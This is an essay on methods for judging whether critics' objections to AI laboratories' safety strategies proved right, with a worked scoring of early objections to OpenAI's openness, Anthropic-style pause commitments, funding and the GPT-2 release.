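Bets come first because both sides have to agree in advance on what would prove one of them wrong. In autumn 2023, Hubinger and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued about whether the RSP contained any real conditions for stopping. Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that its security commitments would lead Anthropic to pause, and suggested a market. Habryka set one up on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Bettors in *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them* predict whether the commitments will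 make the company hold back more powerful models for a month or longer.

Habryka and Hubinger decide the answer together. If they disagree, Habryka asks Buck Shlegeris, Nate Soares, Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, in that order, and moves on when someone doesn't reply within a day or so. The market resolves when Anthropic reaches ASL-4, or earlier if both men think that the answer will no longer change. A trader asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments. Habryka said that he would resolve the market as YES if the new ones were more or less strictly stronger, and otherwise as NO, because the original ones would then not have mattered. (Read literally, this would allow a YES without any pause. He presumably meant that a pause under stronger commitments would count too.)

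Soon after the market opened, its estimated chance of a pause was 35 per cent, which one critic of the policy took as a sign that the security commitment might be more concrete than it had seemed. The figure on Manifold later fell to 21 per cent, then 11, and was about zero by April 2026. Williams and Freund note that the 2026 policy turned some of Anthropic's unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, so under Habryka's rule the answer looks like NO. It is unclear whether the two men have formally settled it.

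Traders found gaps even in terms this detailed. One pointed out that a pause of a month or two, followed by some token safety work, would count as YES, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at only about 5 per cent. Another read the policy as requiring nothing until after Anthropic had developed an ASL-3 model. Hubinger himself had said he didn't know whether Anthropic would announce an internal pause. Karnofsky, the third fallback judge, has since joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of the policy.

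Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* avoids most of these problems. It resolves as YES if one of the three companies announces, before 1 January 2026, that it is pausing all training runs above a certain size and cites safety as the reason. Almost anyone could judge that from the news. However, the terms count a one-day pause but exclude a secret pause that lasts a year. Simple terms like these are easier to score, but Habryka and Hubinger's are closer to what they disagreed about.

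A public text preserves the critic's words and usually the date, but the words can be vague, and the critic can edit them later. During the argument about Yudkowsky, one commenter changed a comment while the other was replying to the earlier version, and remarked that LessWrong should make edits easier to see. An archived copy preserves the original wording. Writers can strengthen a public text by saying what would change their minds. In the post above that thread, the writer promised to publicly admit being wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at serious cost, and asked readers to send a reminder if no admission came.

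A witness's report from the time, such as an email sent the same evening, may not have the critic's exact words, but the witness wrote it without knowing how things would turn out. One such email from LessOnline would probably have settled the argument about Yudkowsky.

Habryka's own "I told you so" is mainly a later recollection. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he recalled telling people, online and at events, that Anthropic could not secure itself against state-backed hackers and would change its security thresholds before it had to meet them. He named Ryan Greenblatt as someone who could attest to his frustration, which makes his recollection better than an unsupported memory. Since he said some of it online, a collector may be able to find the original and move the objection up to the second kind.

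Fischhoff's work on hindsight showed that recollections are unreliable. A worse problem for a count is that critics seldom bring up their own failed objections, so including recollections adds successes but hardly any failures, even if every recollection is accurate. The collector should keep recollections, label them as such, and calculate the hit rate with and without them.

### What a count of public texts misses

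Counting only public texts also misses objections from people who can't write in public. On *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a running thread on LessWrong, one commenter reported that Anthropic had released them from a concealed non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. The company's position on other employees was still unclear. In a count of public texts, a former employee with such an agreement looks the same as one who had no complaints. Junior staff may also keep quiet without a contract, because they need their colleagues' goodwill and their next job.

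McLean found more opposition to the field's standard views in his interviews than he had expected. This may be partly because he had asked people to answer from their own view of the world rather than defer to others. If experts disagree more in interviews than in print, a count of public texts will probably understate the number of objections.

The effect of this on the hit rate is harder to judge. Insiders know more, so their objections may be better than the public ones. But private information can also support the decision. aysja complained that people had answered several criticisms of Anthropic by saying things wouldn't seem so bad if aysja knew what was happening "behind the scenes". They couldn't say what that was, so nobody outside could check.

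A critic who can't publish an objection can still prove when they wrote it. Karnofsky, for instance, has a private document about the circumstances in which he thinks a company should pause on its own. Someone with such a document can give a sealed copy to a person both sides trust, or publish a hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing about the text but lets anyone check later whether it has changed. This only works if the critic also says how many documents there are, because otherwise they could seal twenty predictions and open only the one that came true.

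## Deciding whether an objection was right, wrong or irrelevant

A dated record shows when a critic made an objection. To find out whether the critic was right, a judge still has to compare the objection with what happened. One verdict on a whole essay seldom works, because an essay can contain half a dozen objections that turn out differently.

### From an essay to claims

The judge should split each essay into claims, and note for each one the result the critic predicted, the mechanism behind it and the date by which it should have shown. Take an invented essay from March 2020 about Larch, an invented AI laboratory:

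> Funding Larch is a mistake and will end badly. Training large models will soon cost more than its donors can pay, so within three years it will be selling models to businesses. It won't have ten researchers by next summer, because good researchers don't join laboratories they have never heard of. The two founders will quarrel over money, and one will leave before the end of 2021. Larch's computers have hardly any protection, so somebody will steal a model. Larch also plans to publish all its code, which will help criminals. One more competitor will make the big companies release their models sooner.

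| Predicted result | Mechanism | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Larch sells models to businesses | Training costs more than donors can pay | March 2023 |
| Larch has fewer than ten researchers | Good people avoid unknown laboratories | Summer 2021 |
| One founder leaves | A quarrel over money | End of 2021 |
| Somebody steals a model | Poor security | March 2023 (inferred) |
| Criminals use Larch's code | Larch publishes all of it | March 2023 (inferred) |
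| Big companies release models sooner | Competition from Larch | March 2023 (inferred) |

The essay's first and last sentences aren't scored as claims. The first, "Funding Larch is a mistake", is the conclusion that the other claims support, and the last, "it will all end badly", is too vague to score.

The critic gave deadlines for only three claims. For the others, the judge used the longest of those deadlines, three years, and marked it as inferred, since the critic may have had ten years in mind. If a longer deadline would change the verdict, the judge should say so.

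The hit rate depends on how finely the judge splits an essay into claims. "Larch will sell its models" and "businesses will pay for Larch's models" are the same claim, and listing both would give the critic two successes for one correct prediction. A workable rule is to separate two claims only if each could come true without the other. Ideally, the person who splits the essay doesn't know what happened, because anyone who does will be tempted to divide up the successes and lump the failures together. For famous decisions there may be no such person, in which case two people who disagree can split the essay separately, as with the search for objections.

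### Six verdicts

Suppose it is April 2023. Larch began selling its models to businesses in 2022, after the cost of training outgrew its donations. The critic was right about this, because the predicted result happened before the deadline and for the reason the critic gave. Predictions rarely come true exactly, so the judge should write down what would count as close enough before looking up what happened.

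One founder left in 2021, but because of illness, so the critic was right about the result for the wrong reason. Somebody who had acted on the warning, perhaps by finding a deputy for each founder, would have benefited. But the departure is no evidence that the critic understands how laboratories fall apart, so it's a poor reason to trust the critic's next warning.

Larch had 25 researchers by the summer of 2021, so the claim about hiring was wrong. A prediction counts as wrong when its deadline has passed, its conditions applied and the result did not occur. A headcount is easy to check, but many objections concern harm that could go unnoticed. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter about health and environmental regulation, Hansen and Tickner warn that people misread a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. They call a feared risk unreal only when there is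 at least "high confidence" in the evidence against it, which begins at 67 per cent on the scale they use.

Larch also gave up its plan to publish its code, because its lawyers were worried about patents. That makes the objection to publishing moot. The critic might well have been right if Larch had gone ahead, but nobody can know, so the objection is left out of the hit rate. An objection is also moot if it depends on a condition that never arises.

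Nobody stole a model, but that may be because Larch's operations manager read the essay and hired two security engineers. If so, the essay was a self-defeating warning, meaning that people prevented the harm it predicted by acting on it. Marking the objection wrong would penalise the critic for being useful.

Something like this happened with bacon. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve meat and prevent botulism, can form carcinogens called nitrosamines in the body. American regulators decided against a ban, but in 1978 they made producers use less nitrite and add an ingredient that inhibits the reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, hardly any bacon contained confirmable levels of nitrosamines. Lieberman and Kwon later described the case against nitrites as one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". Hansen and Tickner think the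 episode looks more like sensible risk management.

Any critic whose prediction failed can claim this verdict by saying that people listened. The judge therefore needs evidence that somebody acted because of the warning and that the harm was otherwise likely. Thefts of models from similar laboratories that had ignored their security would show that the harm was likely. This can be hard to establish, as it was with the millennium bug. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reported that the European Environment Agency considered it a possible example of a precaution that proved unnecessary. But programmers had spent years repairing computers before 1 January 2000, so an uneventful new year might mean that the danger was small or that they had removed it. When the judge can't tell, the verdict is unresolved.

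The last claim about Larch is also unresolved. Some big companies did release models sooner, but they might have done so anyway. Other claims are unresolved because their deadline hasn't passed or the evidence is disputed. A judge who feels obliged to decide such claims will mostly rely on personal preference.

Of the essay's six claims, one was right, one was wrong, and one, about the founder's departure, was right for the wrong reason. The other three stay out of the hit rate. The hit rate is one in three if the departure claim counts as a failure and two in three if it counts as a success. The lower figure is the better guide to the critic's judgement, but with so few resolved claims neither means much. Self-defeating warnings belong beside the hit rate as a separate number, because a critic whose warnings all prevented the harm would otherwise have no record.

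### What would have happened otherwise

Decision-makers often face objections to several courses of action and then take only one. The objections to the others usually stay unresolved for good.

The swine flu scare of 1976 is a clear case. Hansen and Tickner describe how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill that January with a new strain of flu resembling the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. One of the soldiers died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire American population. A member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. By some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed this during a break and rejected it because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill.

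They may have been right about the delay. But nobody stored the vaccine and no epidemic came, so their objection never faced a test.

The objections to vaccinating everybody are easier to judge. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December. By then officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. Two British researchers had infected six volunteers with the virus, seen only minor symptoms in four of them, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely and mass vaccination unnecessary. They were right and had given a reason for their view. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's Health Research Group had called everyone too alarmist and hinted at a plot to waste taxpayers' money. It was right about the alarmism, but the alleged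 plot would need evidence of its own.

In this case we know roughly what would have happened without the programme. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so Americans would have been safe from it without the vaccine. People who judge AI safety strategy will hardly ever have such a good comparison.

A bad outcome doesn't show that a critic's advice was sound, because the alternative might have gone worse. Suppose a decision had a 40 per cent chance of going badly and the best alternative had a 60 per cent chance. A critic argues for the alternative, the decision-makers refuse, and things go badly. The critic was right to predict trouble, but following the advice would have made trouble more likely. In Baron and Hershey's case of the heart operation, a relative who begged the physician not to operate would have seemed vindicated when the patient died, even though the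 odds favoured operating.

"This will go badly" and "this will go worse than the alternative" are separate claims. The judge can often score the first, but the second requires a view about another option open at the time and will usually stay unresolved. With RSPs, for example, critics who predicted that Anthropic would not keep its pause pledge can point to an outcome. Some of them also claimed that lobbying governments would have achieved more with the same effort. No outcome settles that claim, and Karnofsky thinks that events since 2023 count against it.

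Comparing the outcomes of two similar companies that faced the same choice and chose differently can sometimes provide a little evidence, but companies differ in so many ways that this is seldom conclusive. It helps more if the critics said at the time what they would do instead and what they expected from it. Otherwise, they can compare the decision with an alternative that was never tested against practical limits such as budgets or elections.

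The counterfactual problem also works in a critic's favour. A decision may have turned out well by luck, or an alternative might have turned out better. A critic who said there were better uses for the money may therefore have been right even if the project succeeded, whereas a prediction that it would do harm was wrong if it did none.

### When to judge

Verdicts can keep changing for decades. In Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, J.W. Anderson reviews a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University judged 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had written about them in 1977. Mazur returned to them a generation later because better knowledge had changed the judgement on many of them.

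It's right to wait before deciding whether a danger was real. Waiting is less suitable for judging whether people handled a warning sensibly, because they had to act on what they knew at the time. For its first volume of case studies, the European Environment Agency asked authors to assess in the "spirit of the times", not with hindsight, how people had coped, according to edie. The same objection can therefore need two judgments, one using the latest evidence to decide whether it came true and another using the evidence available at the time of the decision to decide whether ignoring it was foolish.

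The recent argument over the "doomers", people who warn that AI might wipe out humanity, shows how quickly a verdict can become outdated. When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* described him as the company's last influential leader known to question chief executive Sam Altman's push to deploy AI fast. According to the article, people who thought it would be a crime to slow AI down now ran the industry, and the doomers' scenarios had looked increasingly far-fetched as the public got used to AI's limits, but it conceded that the danger "could still happen".

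There was good reason then to say the doomers had lost the argument inside the companies, but that verdict now looks premature. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The verdict may still prove correct, since pauses can end and companies can ignore essays. The companies may also be reacting more to their own accidents than to anything the doomers said.

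Whether AI will wipe out humanity was unresolved in May 2024 and still is. Sutskever's departure was evidence about who had power at OpenAI, and so is a pause in training, but we can't learn much about extinction from either. The Axios article was mostly about influence, so a reader who took its headline as a verdict on the danger would have marked a warning wrong because the people who gave it had lost an internal power struggle.

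Yudkowsky asked people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up. Following that rule would prevent hasty verdicts like this one. For example, nobody could have marked him wrong on the day Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy.

Some objections can be proved right but never wrong. If a cynic objects that a company will eventually abandon its policy, the cynic is right on the day it does. As long as the company keeps the policy, the cynic can reply that it isn't over yet.

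Leaving out a deadline can greatly inflate a critic's hit rate. Suppose a critic predicts that the companies will abandon ten different policies, without saying when, and after five years they have abandoned four. The other six predictions are still unresolved, so the critic's hit rate is four out of four. With a five-year deadline, it would have been four out of ten. A longer wait also makes a prediction more likely to come true, even if the critic had no insight. If a policy has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing each year for whatever reason, it has a 41 per cent chance of lapsing within five years and an 88 per cent chance within twenty.

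Judging a policy only by how it ended also leaves out what it achieved before then. If an RSP made a company improve its security for two years, the policy wasn't empty during those years, even if the company later abandoned it.

A judge can keep the fair half of Yudkowsky's request by tying the deadline to an event. For a promise, the obvious event is the first time keeping it would require the company to give up something important. Until then the objection is unresolved, unless the company withdraws the promise. If the company keeps the promise when that time comes, the cynic was wrong, and if it breaks the promise or withdraws it beforehand, the cynic was right. By this standard, the February 2026 revision would count in favor of anyone who can show they predicted it. If the event might never happen, the judge also needs a calendar date after which the objection is moot.

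### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The closest precedent for this kind of count comes from health and environmental regulation. Supporters of the precautionary principle think that governments should sometimes act against a serious possible danger before anyone has proved it. Opponents reply that this leads to many false alarms. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined whether it does in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

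They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and found 88. They compared each one with the scientific evidence, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then reviews by national bodies, and finally journal articles. A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least high confidence, that the risk wasn't there.

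Only four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner printed the full list in 2013, in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, and a count of its entries gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
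| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false positives were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case the disease Southern corn leaf blight came back. The warning about the blight was right that the disease would return but wrong about the harvest, because the blight did far less damage than the year before. Saccharin does cause bladder cancer in rats, though scientists now generally agree that humans don't react the same way. Hansen and Tickner think most of these decisions were reasonable when officials made them, and say that even in hindsight it isn't obvious that vaccinating everyone against swine flu was the wrong choice.

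In *Regulatory False Positives*, Louis Anthony Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of a count but argued that the criteria Hansen and colleagues used to sort cases labelled many very uncertain risks as real, even where nobody had demonstrated any harm. In his view, they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria can classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the team found so few false positives. The team replied in the same journal, and Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some of the cases differently.

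The definition matters at least as much when counting warnings. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is one of the best-known false alarms in medicine, and large studies have found no such link. It isn't among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but in a count of objections the claim would clearly be a failure.

The hit rate therefore depends heavily on which categories are counted. If we count only the real risks and the four false positives, 28 of 32 warnings were right, or 88 per cent. Treating all 11 alarms without regulation as mistaken, which is probably too harsh, lowers the rate to 28 of 43, or 65 per cent. If the 32 undecided cases all proved harmless as well, it would be 28 of 75, or 37 per cent.

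None of these figures shows how often health warnings in general prove correct, because of how the list was compiled. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books, several of them by critics of regulation. The list would leave out warnings that everyone accepted as correct and false alarms that everyone had forgotten. This also weakens Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, the real dangers that regulators ignored. The case studies in the agency's first volume were all false negatives, and nobody had collected the two kinds in the same way. The comparison has still had some influence. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a book that defends the principle partly by citing the many cases in which a lack of precaution did severe harm.

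The study does show that people who collect other people's false alarms can be badly wrong about them, since their lists included acid rain, the destruction of the ozone layer and global warming. Even if Cox is right and half of the 28 real risks belong with the false positives, there would be only 18 false positives out of 88. A count may well turn up fewer mistaken warnings than people expect, so a list of the doomers' failed predictions needs checking as much as a list of their successes.

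Mazur's 31 controversies are a better sample for estimating how often warnings are valid, because Lawless had chosen them as public issues and not as suspected mistakes. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings (58 per cent) valid and the other 13 invalid. The amount and tone of the news coverage were unrelated to whether a warning was valid.

Weather forecasters are a closer comparison still, because they issue official warnings and routinely check them against what happened. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) report that 76 per cent of American tornado warnings in 2003 were false alarms, though they argue that the usual scoring method misstates the true number. The warnings are worth having even at that rate, because a missed tornado can kill people.

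## A worked count: objections to OpenAI, 2015–2019

Weather services routinely check their tornado warnings against what happened, but nobody does the same with objections from critics of AI safety strategy. OpenAI is a good test case because people argued about it in public from its first week.

### Four decisions

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015. In a press release reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), they said that as a non-profit they could concentrate on doing good because they didn't need to earn a financial return. They had nearly $1 billion in funding and promised to share their patents with the world, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*. The co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained this openness in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought a world with many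 AIs was probably better than one with a few. Altman expected the occasional bad actor among them, and said that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone".

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, began overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

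In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version because it feared misuse. It later released a partial version, and then the full version some months after that.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It did this because it needed far more money than it had and investors would want a return, as Irpan (2020) explained in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*.

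### Would openness help the careless?

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined two developers, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape human control and will test his for as long as it takes, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and turn the AI on. Openness would therefore let the most careless person in the world decide how soon that happens.

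Alexander made clear that this argument assumes a hard takeoff, a jump from weak to superhuman AI too fast for anyone to react, and that it also assumes powerful AI is difficult to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, he wrote, openness has a real benefit, because it keeps anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI.

May (2015) made a similar point in *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* by asking whether anyone would publish instructions for a nuclear bomb in the hope that more good people than bad people would build one.

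The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most careful version. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. Suppose making a finished AI safe takes another six months. A developer two years ahead could do this work without losing the lead, but one two months ahead could not. Bostrom did not oppose openness in general, and he expected its short-term effects to be mostly good and its effect on the speed of AI progress to be modest.

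After GPT-2, OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another large language model (the numbers it learns in training) until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It has kept its strongest models closed. OpenAI had therefore largely dropped the policy Alexander attacked before anyone had an AI of the kind he feared, which makes his objection moot.

The objection may also have been a self-defeating warning. Willison (2024) quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, conceded that publishing everything would make it easy for "someone unscrupulous" to build an unsafe AI if there was a hard takeoff. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing was right for now because it helped with recruitment. The email follows Alexander's reasoning so closely that Sutskever had probably read him or somebody who argued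 the same way. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its models to itself once it began selling access to them, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. The objection doesn't count toward the hit rate in either case.

If Sutskever's view was the general one among the founders, Alexander was objecting to a policy they never meant to keep. He could hardly have known this from Altman's interview. The founding statement is less clear, because it survives in two versions. In Conn's copy, the founders want AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's website (2015) has only "as possible". Only a critic who read Conn's copy would have seen an exception for safety.

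Not everyone who cared about safety objected. In *OpenAI*, Goertzel called the new organisation "a Very Good Thing" and thought that open-sourcing advanced AI was the best route to safety. He was running his own open-source AI project at the time. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* answered Alexander by arguing that a fast takeoff was unlikely and that governments could detect secret AI systems by the resources they used. If the objection to openness is moot, the praise for openness is moot too.

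Two smaller objections from the same month are also moot. Alexander argued that nobody needed OpenAI to prevent a monopoly, because the American government would break up any company that got too powerful. No company has had a monopoly on AI, so the government hasn't had to break one up. *OpenAI* (2015), a news item on the launch, reports that Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, stressed in the Guardian that researchers needed open data as well as open algorithms. OpenAI soon stopped releasing its best algorithms, so it hardly tested whether open algorithms alone would have been enough.

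The objections from Patrick Lin, a philosopher who studies the ethics of automation, are harder to score. In *What Will It Take to Build Virtuous AI?* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015), he asked who would get to define a good outcome for humanity, and pointed out that removing the profit motive doesn't necessarily stop things from going wrong. The table below omits both because the first is a good question but not a prediction, and the second could never turn out false.

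### Would a second laboratory start a race?

Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) is now probably the best-known early attack on OpenAI after Alexander's. People remember it for its claim that DeepMind had a comfortable lead and could have taken its time, but a credible rival would make both companies rush. Hoffman argued that rushing is dangerous because making AI safe is harder than making it powerful.

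Hoffman's post considered two possibilities. If the two laboratories were working on something relevant to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, then OpenAI would make a race more likely. If they weren't, then OpenAI would draw money, attention and talented people away from groups that worked on the real problem, such as MIRI. He thought the second possibility was more likely, so the race warning that people now credit him with depended on an assumption he thought was probably false.

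He deserves some credit for setting out both cases, but one half of an objection with this structure will always fail or become irrelevant. Counting only the race would give him a perfect record.

There is a race now. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Musk fell out with OpenAI and approached researchers about starting a rival, according to a news report that a commenter quoted on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog. This is fairly good evidence for Hoffman's claim, but the race might have happened anyway. Alexander wrote in December 2015 that people in the field had given him the impression that competition was already heating up, with several careless teams moving faster than anyone expected. He guessed that this had made the founders desperate enough to create OpenAI. People at OpenAI have also argued that progress depended mainly on better hardware and on research done elsewhere.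 The race claim is therefore counted as right but disputed.

Hoffman's doubt about relevance looks wrong. OpenAI and DeepMind have both built very general systems with methods that grew out of the deep learning they were doing in 2017. Nobody has built a superintelligence, though, so someone who thinks language models won't lead to one could still call the claim unresolved.

Hoffman's suspicion that safety groups would find it harder to raise money also looks wrong. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and in late 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years. MIRI might have received more if OpenAI hadn't existed. Because Hoffman assumed in making this prediction that OpenAI's research was irrelevant, one could also call the prediction moot.

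In the comments, somebody replied that people in machine learning weren't doing anything close to AGI, and that their research was "not 'general' at all", because even deep learning only worked when a model fitted its specific task. This was a reasonable description of the field in 2017, but it was wrong as a reason not to worry about where the research would lead, since a single model can now write essays, fix software and answer questions about medicine. The commenter was objecting to Hoffman's alarm and not to OpenAI, so the objection belongs in the count only under a rule that includes objections to taking AI risk seriously at all.

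Others doubted that OpenAI could keep up with Google. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board earlier that year, emailed OpenAI's leaders that the organization had no chance of staying relevant beside Google's DeepMind without a dramatic change in its resources. OpenAI published the email in 2024.

A toy model in Bostrom's paper shows why this was a sensible worry. It assumes that building an AI takes *k* key ideas and that a group of *n* researchers finds any given idea within *y* years with probability 1 − e^(−rny), where *r* is the rate for one researcher. A group working in isolation must find all *k* ideas itself, so its chance of success is that probability raised to the power *k*. With *r* = 0.1, *y* = 5 and *k* = 5, a group of ten is about 100 times as likely to succeed as one person working alone. If everybody publishes and the winner is whoever adds the last idea, the group's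 advantage is only about tenfold. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it suggests that a small laboratory has more to gain from openness than a large one.

Musk's objection is moot, because OpenAI did get the resources. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who was around at the time thinks OpenAI would have become irrelevant without more computing power. The same person recalls that "the most careful thinkers" opposed founding OpenAI, but doesn't say who they were, so that recollection can't be counted.

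### The board seat and the profit cap

Hoffman also objected to Open Philanthropy's grant. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), he argued that OpenAI must be getting something other than money out of the deal, because the grant was only about 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. He thought OpenAI was getting the public support of the main funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so other groups would notice.

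In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the EA Forum, a defender of the grant says Altman's attitude was more like a friendly invitation to join in, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined. This account fits Hoffman's premise that OpenAI wasn't desperate for the money, but it doesn't show that Altman wanted an endorsement. That claim is unresolved without better evidence of his motives.

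People who look back on the grant more often complain that the board seat gave little influence. The same defender says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admits that it is hard to tell what difference any one board member made. This complaint would need a dated record from 2017 to count as foresight, so it isn't in the table. The defender also correctly denies that the grant created OpenAI, which was already 15 months old at the time.

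Irpan describes reactions to the capped-profit company that ranged from "yeah makes sense" to outrage, and says he was reluctantly okay with it. The angry critics felt betrayed because OpenAI had promised not to be beholden to profit.

The critics look mostly right to have expected profit to win. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on long-term safety, said when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders, and removed the cap on returns. The non-profit, which became the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and, at least on paper, control of the corporation through the right to appoint its board. A defender could reply that a board answering to a foundation isn't simply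 beholden to profit.

### Was the caution over GPT-2 excessive?

With GPT-2, the critics thought OpenAI was being too careful. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that many academics called the supposed danger overblown or disingenuous. Some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model, arguing that its importance outweighed the risks.

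In March 2025 OpenAI partly came round to their view. In a post about its approach to safety, it described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution". It explained that people who expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap have to practise for it by treating today's weak systems as if they were far more dangerous. OpenAI now expected gradual progress, and preferred to release systems and learn from how people used them.

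Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the decisions about GPT-2 and accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was entirely consistent with its current approach, and that many security experts had thanked it at the time. He denied that the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap, writing that "none of it" did.

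OpenAI and its critics disagreed about several things. The easiest to judge is how dangerous GPT-2 was, and the critics were right that it was less dangerous than OpenAI feared. Anyone has been able to download the full model since 2019, and nobody seems to have traced a disaster to it. Delaying the release may have helped by giving people time to prepare, but it can't have prevented misuse by keeping the model secret, because OpenAI eventually released it.

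Whether OpenAI should have waited is a separate question, which depends on what people could have known in February 2019. Suppose there were good grounds then for putting the chance of serious misuse at 5 per cent, and that waiting would have prevented 100 units of harm from that misuse but lost 2 units of research. Waiting would prevent 5 units of harm on average and lose only 2 of research, so it would be the right choice, even though critics who said nothing bad would happen would be right 19 times out of 20. If the chance was only 1 per cent, waiting would prevent 1 unit of harm on average for the same loss, and the critics would have been right about the decision as well. The later discovery that GPT-2 was harmless doesn't show which figure was reasonable. Relying on it would be outcome bias, like blaming the physician in Baron and Hershey's experiment because the patient died.

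The last disagreement is about why OpenAI was cautious. Brundage was there, but he was also defending his own work, and both he and the company gave their accounts six years later. In 2019, OpenAI cited the risk of malicious use. People can worry that a text generator will help spammers without believing that AGI will arrive overnight, so Brundage has the stronger case here.

He was mainly worried about future decisions. He argued that if a company treats every precaution that turned out to be unnecessary as a mistake, anyone who raises a concern will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping". Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also had the impression that OpenAI was preparing to justify future departures from its earlier standards.

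### Fourteen claims

The table gives one verdict for each claim and, where a reasonable judge could disagree, a second one.

| Claim | Critic and date | Verdict | Also defensible | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing everything will let careless people build dangerous AI | Alexander on Slate Star Codex and May, December 2015 | Moot | Self-defeating | OpenAI stopped publishing its best models |
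| Governments would break up an AI monopoly, so OpenAI isn't needed to prevent one | Alexander, December 2015 | Moot | | No monopoly arose |
| Open algorithms aren't enough without open data | Lawrence, December 2015 | Moot | | OpenAI stopped opening its best algorithms |
| Openness will tighten the race, so the leader can't pause | Bostrom, 2016 | Moot | Right | The race tightened, but mostly after OpenAI became less open |
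| OpenAI will make a race with DeepMind more likely | Hoffman, 2017 | Right | Unresolved | The race may have been coming anyway |
| The laboratories' work is probably irrelevant to superintelligence | Hoffman, 2017 | Wrong | Unresolved | Their methods led to very general systems |
| Safety groups will find it harder to raise money | Hoffman, 2017 | Wrong | Moot | MIRI's grants from Open Philanthropy grew |
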